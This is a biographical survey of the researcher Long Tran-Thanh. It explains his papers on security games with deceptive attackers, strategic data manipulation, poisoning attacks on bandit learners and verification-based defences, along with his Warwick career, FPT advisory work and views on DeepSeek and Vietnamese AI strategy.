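Security games model situations in which an opponent responds to what the defender does. A poacher, for example, may go elsewhere once rangers start patrolling an area, whereas a freelancer's average quality doesn't change when an employer measures it. In these games, a defender with too few patrols to cover every target commits to a plan, usually a random one with fixed probabilities, and an attacker observes it and responds. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports that the United States Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshal Service and Los Angeles airport have used scheduling systems based on such games.

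To work out the best plan, a defender normally needs to know what the attacker wants. Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016) dropped that requirement in *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*. In their model, the defender covers up to *k* of *n* targets in each of *T* rounds, and the attacker strikes up to *m* targets without seeing which ones are covered that round. The defender doesn't know how much the targets are worth or how the attacker chooses among them, and sees only what happens at the targets it covers.

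An attack on target *i* gives the defender a payoff of *U*<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup> if it has covered the target and a lower payoff of *U*<sub>i</sub><sup>u</sup> if it hasn't. Let *v*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the defender covers the target and *a*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the attacker strikes it, and 0 otherwise. The total payoff for the round is then

$$\sum_{i} v_i a_i \,(U_i^c - U_i^u) + \sum_{i} a_i U_i^u .$$

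The defender cannot control the second sum, so its task is to maximize the first. That makes this a bandit problem in which the learner pulls several arms at once and an opponent sets the rewards.

The algorithm, FPL-UE, keeps a running estimate of the total reward at each target. In most rounds it adds random noise to the estimates, which makes its choices hard to predict, and covers the targets that then have the highest estimates. In a small share of rounds it picks at random from a set of plans that together cover every target.

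When the algorithm finds an attack, it has to divide the reward by the probability of covering that target, as EXP3.BwK does for its arms. That probability is hard to compute exactly, so the algorithm repeatedly simulates its own choice and counts the tries until the target comes up. The random rounds keep any target from becoming so unlikely that this count grows too large.

Xu and colleagues proved that the regret is at most of order

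$$\sqrt{k\,m\,T \min(m,k) \ln n} .$$

Regret is measured against the best *fixed* set of targets in hindsight. If the game lasts four times as long, the limit on total regret doubles, so the limit on average regret per round halves. They also proved that FPL-UE collects nearly *k*/*n* of the reward available to a defender who sees every attack coming. That guarantee is weak, because covering *k* of the *n* targets at random in every round would achieve the same share. FPL-UE does better than random coverage when attacks keep returning to the same targets.

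Xu and colleagues simulated games with 100 targets and 10 patrols against five kinds of attacker. FPL-UE's average regret converged within 1,000 rounds in every case. An earlier algorithm without the random rounds failed to converge against attackers who always struck the same targets and against those who responded to past patrols. FPL-UE did about as well as SUQR, a model of human attackers that requires their payoffs and a record of past attacks, though SUQR was slightly better against two of the five kinds. They plot only one randomly generated game for each setting but report the same trend in others.

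*Low Resource-Reallocation Defense Strategies for Repeated Security Games With No Prior Knowledge*, a later paper by other researchers, also counts how often the defender has to move its patrols.

### Attackers who lie

Other researchers had designed methods for inferring what an attacker wants by trying out different patrol plans and observing how the attacker responds. These methods assume that the attacker responds honestly. Tran-Thanh and several colleagues, led by Jiarui Gan of Oxford, examined what happens when the attacker responds dishonestly.

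*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The ranger gets 1 for catching the poacher in area 1, 0.99 for catching him in area 2, and −1 for missing him. The poacher loses 1 if caught. He is equally likely to be one of two types, depending on black-market prices. Type A gains 3 from a successful attack on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2, while type B gains 1 from either.

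Against a type A poacher, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives an average payoff of 0.5. Against type B, the ranger does best by dividing the time equally, which gives 0. But if a type A poacher always responds as type B would, the ranger will divide the time equally. The poacher can then attack area 1 and gain 1 on average instead of 0, while the ranger's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.

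The ranger can counter this deception by committing in advance to a policy, which is a plan for each type the poacher might appear to be. When the poacher looks like type B, the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type B would then attack area 2. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would have to do the same and would lose on average, so he does better by being honest. The ranger's average payoff over both types is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers were always honest and 0 if the ranger ignores the deception.

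In larger games such policies can be very hard to find. Gan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/*K* of the best payoff when there are *K* types. The problem becomes manageable when the number of types is small and fixed, or when the defender may choose randomly among several plans for each type and ensures that honesty is always the attacker's best choice.

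*Manipulating a Learning Defender*, written with Bo An of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and others, gives a sharper result for security games. Suppose one guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either, while the attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B. If the guard is at A three-quarters of the time, the attacker expects 0.75 from either target, and the defender loses 0.25 on average from an attack on A. If the attacker pretends to value both equally, the defender learns to divide the guard's time equally. The attacker then expects 1.5 from attacking A, and the defender loses 0.5 on average.

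That equal division is the defender's maximin plan, the one that does best if the attacker strikes wherever the defender would lose most. A defender can work it out from its own payoffs without learning about the attacker. Gan and colleagues proved that leading the defender to a maximin plan is always one of the attacker's best lies, so the effort to learn may be wasted.

A small change to the plan again removes the incentive to lie. If the guard covers B only 49% of the time, an attacker who claims to value both targets equally has to strike B and gets about 0.5, less than he would get by being honest. For a known, finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues gave a fast algorithm for finding the best policy. They scored each policy by the attacker type against which the defender gets the smallest share of what it would get if that attacker were honest.

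They proposed a simpler rule for when the list is unknown. An honest attacker is often indifferent between several targets, and the defender can steer him to one of them with a tiny change in coverage. Under the rule, the defender picks that target at random, giving more weight to those where an attack hurts the defender less. An honest attacker loses nothing, but a liar can no longer count on attacking the target he wants.

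In simulations with 100 random attacker types, the defender lost little by ignoring deception. It lost much more when the types also included one whose interests were exactly opposed to its own, because other attackers want to imitate that type. With the best policy, the defender sometimes did nearly as well as it would have against an honest attacker.

Both papers assume that the attacker never stops pretending. In practice, an attacker might pretend only until the defender has settled on a plan, then strike wherever he gains most. Gan and colleagues left this case out because the change in behaviour would reveal the lie and complicate the game. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studied how a player can best mislead a learning opponent in more general games.

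### Work with Jennings, An, Tambe and Han

Jennings co-authored about half of the 65 papers that Tran-Thanh lists up to 2020, on subjects from crowdsourcing to security. Rogers mainly co-authored the earlier work on sensors, bandits and crowdsourcing. Stein continued with crowdsourcing, including a 2019 paper on how to learn the best prizes for a contest.

Tran-Thanh worked with Bo An on stopping criminals who move through a network, such as robbers escaping by road. A 2017 paper of theirs extended the repeated game to networks. Research Features links this work to drug trafficking, though Tran-Thanh told the magazine that it was still theoretical. He, An and Jennings also worked on protecting traffic-control systems from attack. Tran-Thanh's team was responsible for finding patterns in road sensor data, An worked on the game theory, and Jennings led the cyber security work.

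Milind Tambe, then at the University of Southern California, co-wrote several security papers with Tran-Thanh. In *Deceiving cyber adversaries* (2018), the defender deceives the attacker. They also wrote about patrols against poachers when prior information is unreliable, and about allocating housing to homeless young people.

With The Anh Han of Teesside University, Tran-Thanh studied how an outsider can get a population to cooperate at the lowest cost. In their models, individuals tend to copy successful behaviour, and the outsider can spend money to reward cooperation. Paying everyone who cooperates may waste money where cooperation would have spread anyway, so the outsider must decide when to pay and how much. They published a first version of this work in 2015 and two more papers in 2018, one about populations in which individuals interact only with their neighbours.

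## Warwick since about 2020: posts, research group and views on AI

Tran-Thanh moved to the University of Warwick in 2019 or 2020, judging by the dates on his teaching page. The Warwick module listed there is Foundations of Computing, a master's course. Warwick's submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, lists him as one of seven "strategic appointments" in one of the computer science department's research themes.

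He became a professor in 2024. FPT (2024), a Vietnamese technology company that he advises, announced the promotion on 21 July and wrote that he would start teaching as a professor on 1 August. One University of Warwick contact list still calls him an associate professor, but it is probably out of date, since the department's staff page lists him as a professor.

As Deputy Head of Department, he directs the department's research. He also chairs the university's Digital Research Spotlight, an interdisciplinary programme. He held both roles by November 2024. He was previously a Turing Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. India Education Diary's *University of Warwick names 37 researchers who become Turing Fellows* lists him among the 37. The fellowship had ended by November 2024, when the University of Science, Ho Chi Minh City, described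 it as a previous post.

From 2018 to 2024 he sat on the board of IFAAMAS, the foundation that runs AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. He was a local co-chair of AAMAS in 2021 and 2023, and of KR, a conference on knowledge representation, in 2021 and 2024. He has the same role for AAMAS 2027. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, lists him as an associate editor of two journals, *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* and *Artificial Intelligence*. He and his co-authors won the latter's Prominent Paper Award in 2021.

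He has worked for FPT since February 2022, advising its AI centre in the Vietnamese city of Quy Nhon on research and product strategy. With a grant from Google Research, he and an FPT team also worked with AfriScout, a non-governmental organisation, to build a system for managing grassland in Africa. In an announcement about him, FPT says the system has reached more than two million farmers, but it does not explain how the farmers were counted.

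### The Human-Agent Learning lab

Tran-Thanh's research group, the Human-Agent Learning lab, aims to help mixed teams of people and software combine their strengths, for example when human rescuers work with unmanned vehicles. It also aims to find out how far selfish people can manipulate a learning system, and how to protect the system from them.

The lab's member list dates from about 2020, and all six doctoral students on it were at Southampton. Nicholas Bishop, whom Enrico Gerding also supervised, studied problems in which one side chooses first and the other responds. Taha Gunes looked for weaknesses in systems that rate people's trustworthiness, and Le Cong Dinh studied learning in games. The other three worked on applying algebraic topology to machine learning, spreading influence through networks, and miners who cheat in blockchain systems. Among earlier members, Mosaddek Khan had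 become an assistant professor at the University of Dhaka and Edoardo Manino a postdoctoral researcher at Southampton.

An undergraduate, Balint Gucsi, continued the work on "bother cost" from the home-energy project. In 2020 he, Tran-Thanh and three others published a paper on how a social robot can ask people what they want without annoying them too much.

Tran-Thanh has remained involved in doctoral recruitment at Warwick. In October 2023, the university's *Artificial Intelligence News* advertised doctoral places in multi-agent systems and named him among the department's researchers in the field. Another Warwick advertisement did the same in autumn 2024.

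### Learning when people will alter their data

In the security games with lying attackers, the defender learned from the attacker's faked behaviour. Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh studied a similar problem in ordinary prediction. For example, an insurer might estimate customers' medical costs from a form and use the estimates to set prices. Customers may distort their answers to get a lower quote, but they don't want to ruin the insurer's predictions in general, so a method that prepares for the worst possible tampering will be too cautious.

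Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal learning from verified training data*, modelled this as a game in which the learner moves first. It publishes a list of weights *w*, one for each item on the form, and its prediction is the weighted sum of the answers. A customer with true answers *x* wants the prediction to be *z*. He submits altered answers x̂ that minimise

$$(w^\top \hat{x} - z)^2 + \gamma \,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 .$$

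The first term is how far the prediction is from what he wants. The second is the cost of altering the answers, which rises with the size of the change. A larger *γ* makes lying more expensive. Solving this for the customer's best response gives the prediction that the learner will actually make:

$$\frac{\gamma\, w^\top x + \|w\|^2 z}{\gamma + \|w\|^2} .$$

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the customer wants. If *γ* is 3, ‖*w*‖² is 1, the honest prediction is £1,000 and the customer wants £600, the insurer will predict £900. If ‖*w*‖² is 3 instead, it will predict £800, because a small change on the form moves the prediction further when the weights are larger.

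The learner can allow for this in advance. In the first case, if the customer's true costs are £1,000, a rule that would predict about £1,133 from his honest answers predicts the correct £1,000 from his altered ones. However, a customer with the same costs who answers honestly gets a quote based on £1,133. The model leaves such people out because it assumes that everyone responds in the way that suits them best.

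To choose its weights, the learner uses a sample of cases that someone has verified, and minimises the total squared error it would make after those people had altered their answers. The error can have several low points as the weights vary, and earlier methods could stop at one that wasn't the lowest. Bishop and colleagues found a way to reach the lowest. They rewrote the error as a ratio *N*/*D* of two quadratic expressions, and for a trial value *q* they computed

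$$F(q) = \min \,(N - qD) .$$

If *F*(*q*) is positive, no choice of weights gives an error as low as *q*, and if it is negative, some choice gives an error below *q*. The algorithm starts with a range from 0 to the error from predicting zero for everyone, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the lowest error. If the range is a million units wide, 21 tests are enough to find the lowest error to within one unit. Each test is a difficult problem, but it has only one constraint, so a theorem called the S-lemma can convert it into a form that standard solvers handle efficiently.

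The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best weights for the verified sample, but these may not be the best for new customers. The learner also needs each person's true answers, true costs and *desired prediction*, as well as the value of *γ*. An audit could establish the true answers and costs, but it is less clear how it would establish what quote someone had hoped for.

Bishop and colleagues tested the algorithm on the medical costs of 1,338 people and on a set of wine ratings. In some tests it halved the average squared error compared with existing methods. The researchers simulated people's attempts to lower their quotes by shifting the true cost to create each desired prediction, so the tests show how much the method gains when its model of behaviour is right.

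In comments that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer thought an earlier method's results looked "suspiciously bad" and asked whether the comparison was fair. The reply settled that concern, but the reviewer was still unsure how significant the work was. The meta-reviewer called the setting "fairly narrow", and another reviewer doubted that the analysis would extend beyond linear prediction.

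Other researchers have nevertheless worked on the same narrow problem, mainly to solve it faster. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) was the first such paper. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) adopted Bishop's formulation and turned it into a simpler problem on a sphere. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) continues this work.

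### Checking feedback for tampering

Tran-Thanh worked on data poisoning, in which someone changes what a bandit learner learns by tampering with its feedback. This is possible because a bandit learner has no separate training stage, unlike Bishop's learner, which is trained on clean data and receives altered data only later. His collaborators were Anshuka Rangi and Massimo Franceschetti, his co-authors on bandits with budgets, and Haifeng Xu, who had worked with him on security games.

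*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who sees which arm the learner pulls and the resulting reward, and can then alter the reward the learner observes. All rewards, altered or not, lie between 0 and 1. Regret still depends on the true rewards.

If an algorithm has logarithmic regret, an attacker can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds *T* by altering a number of rewards that grows only with ln *T*. These algorithms are efficient because they soon stop pulling arms that look poor, but this leaves them with few observations of those arms, so a few false ones can do lasting damage.

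Rangi and colleagues also proved that an attacker can't succeed with substantially less against the standard upper confidence bound policy. The policy keeps returning to every arm, whatever the rewards, because rarely pulled arms have wide margins. After *t* rounds it has pulled each arm at least ln(*t*/2) times. The proof of this bound applies only to long runs: from about 13,000 rounds with two arms, when the policy has pulled each arm at least nine times, and from about 650,000 with ten arms.

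The defence is to let the learner pay to see some true rewards, for instance through a secure channel or an audit. The simplest version, Secure-ETC, works in two stages:

1. It explores until it has identified the best arm with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*T*, and verifies every reward it sees.
2. It pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback.

Tampering in the second stage has no effect because the learner no longer uses the rewards to make decisions. Choosing the wrong arm could increase the regret by as much as *T*, but the chance of doing so is at most 1/*T*, so this adds no more than 1 to the expected regret. The method resembles epsilon-first, except that exploration lasts until the learner is confident enough.

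Secure-ETC keeps regret logarithmic however much the attacker alters. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the difference in average reward between the best arm and arm *i*, the expected number of checks is of order

$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i^2} ,$$

where *i*\* is the best arm. With two arms that pay 1 pound 50% and 70% of the time, and a million rounds, this comes to about 345, apart from a constant factor. If the arms differ by only one percentage point, it rises to about 138,000. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, spreads the checks through the run and has guarantees of the same order. It avoids the small risk that Secure-ETC will still be exploring when the run ends. Rangi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep regret logarithmic with a number of checks that grows substantially more slowly than ln *T*.

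In these results, the learner can make as many checks as it needs. If it is limited to *B* checks and the attacker can alter everything, then for *K* arms the worst-case regret is at least of order *T*√(*K*/*B*). This is because two arms may be too close for the learner to tell apart with *B* checks, so it may pull the worse one for much of the run and the small losses add up. Making a hundred times as many checks lowers this bound only tenfold.

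A third algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, is designed for an attacker who is also limited. The attacker can change rewards by at most *C* in total and must choose the changes before seeing which arm the learner pulls. The algorithm divides its checks equally among the arms, then keeps later estimates for each arm within a permitted margin of that arm's verified average. If the verified average is 0.70, the margin is 0.05 and later, unverified rewards average 0.30, the algorithm uses 0.65.

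Without checks, regret against such an attacker must grow at least in proportion to *C*. Secure-BARBAR limits regret to the smaller of *C* and *T*/√*B*, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms, but those factors are large. With two arms, a million rounds, 10,000 checks and a 5% allowance for each of the two ways the guarantee can fail, the full expression for the second quantity gives a regret of about 914,000, before including an unspecified constant. Regret over a million rounds cannot exceed a million, so the guarantee is of little use at this scale.

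All three defences also depend on checks that the attacker can't corrupt. Rangi and colleagues outlined a method for use against an attacker who sees each pull before acting, which works with limited checks if *C* is known in advance. They left open the case where *C* is unknown and the extension to reinforcement learning, in which an action also affects the situation the learner faces next.

Tran-Thanh gave a seminar on reinforcement learning in Ho Chi Minh City in November 2024. According to the abstract from the city's University of Science, he covered the conditions under which poisoning can succeed against different kinds of learner, and how verification can be used as a defence. The talk drew on papers from AAAI 2022, IJCAI 2022 and AAMAS 2024, and unpublished results.

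### Pruning neural networks before training

More recently, Tran-Thanh has worked on making neural networks smaller. The University of Warwick's *Publications & Research Projects* lists *DPaI: Differentiable Pruning at Initialization with Node-Path Balance Principle*, a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. It is by Xiang, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, including Tran-Thanh and Hongkai Wen, who is also at Warwick.

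Pruning removes some of a network's connections so that it needs less computation. Engineers often prune a network after training it, which reduces the computation needed to use it but not to train it. Pruning at initialisation removes connections before training has shown which ones matter, so the choice has to rest on something else, such as the network's structure.

The "node-path balance" in the title is a balance between two competing properties: the number of nodes and the number of input-to-output paths that a network keeps when connections are removed. For example, a network with two inputs, four middle nodes and two outputs has 16 connections if neighbouring layers are fully connected. If half are removed, keeping one incoming and one outgoing connection for each middle node preserves all four nodes but leaves only four paths. Keeping every connection of just two middle nodes leaves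 eight paths.

Even this small network has 12,870 ways to keep eight connections, and a large one has far too many combinations to try them all. A differentiable method gives each connection a score that can change gradually, then improves the scores step by step with the same kind of calculation that trains the network.

### DeepSeek and Vietnam

In early 2025, Tran-Thanh commented in the Vietnamese press on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost language model had just surprised the industry. His fullest comments are in an interview by Ngô (2025), *Vietnam to master AI technology*, whose English text is an AI translation from Vietnamese. He also spoke to VietNamNet. Both articles are about industrial strategy, and he does not discuss risks from advanced AI in either.

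He told Ngô that restrictions on buying the most powerful chips had pushed DeepSeek to find a cheaper method than its American rivals used. DeepSeek built on published research, simplified its model and released the result openly. He told VietNamNet that smaller but smarter models were "more sustainable" than massive spending on computing power.

However, he gave more weight to people than to engineering choices. He attributed DeepSeek to years of Chinese investment in universities and to a programme that attracted experts of Chinese origin back from abroad. Almost all of DeepSeek's team had trained in China. He argued that a country that only buys technology understands it superficially and keeps paying foreign experts to run it.

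This helps explain why he doesn't think Vietnam should try to build a "second DeepSeek". He thinks Vietnamese AI is at a low level, mainly because it lacks a clear long-term strategy, and that in a race against the largest companies even second place often means failure. Nguyen Xuan Hoai, director of the Vietnam Institute of Artificial Intelligence, was more hopeful in the VietNamNet article, suggesting that DeepSeek's modest budget could inspire a similar effort in Vietnam.

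Tran-Thanh would rather see Vietnamese companies work on local problems that the large firms overlook. They could then sell the results in countries with similar conditions and less AI development, such as Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and parts of Africa. His grassland project with FPT fits that description.

He recommended that Vietnam use large foreign companies' technology in the short term, since they want its government as a customer. He also wanted it to gradually build its own core systems, especially in education, healthcare and national security, and to set clear limits on what it opens to foreign partners. He proposed incentives for domestic companies to build these systems and named FPT, Vingroup and Viettel. He had been advising FPT for three years by then, but Ngô doesn't mention this and identifies him only by his posts at Warwick.
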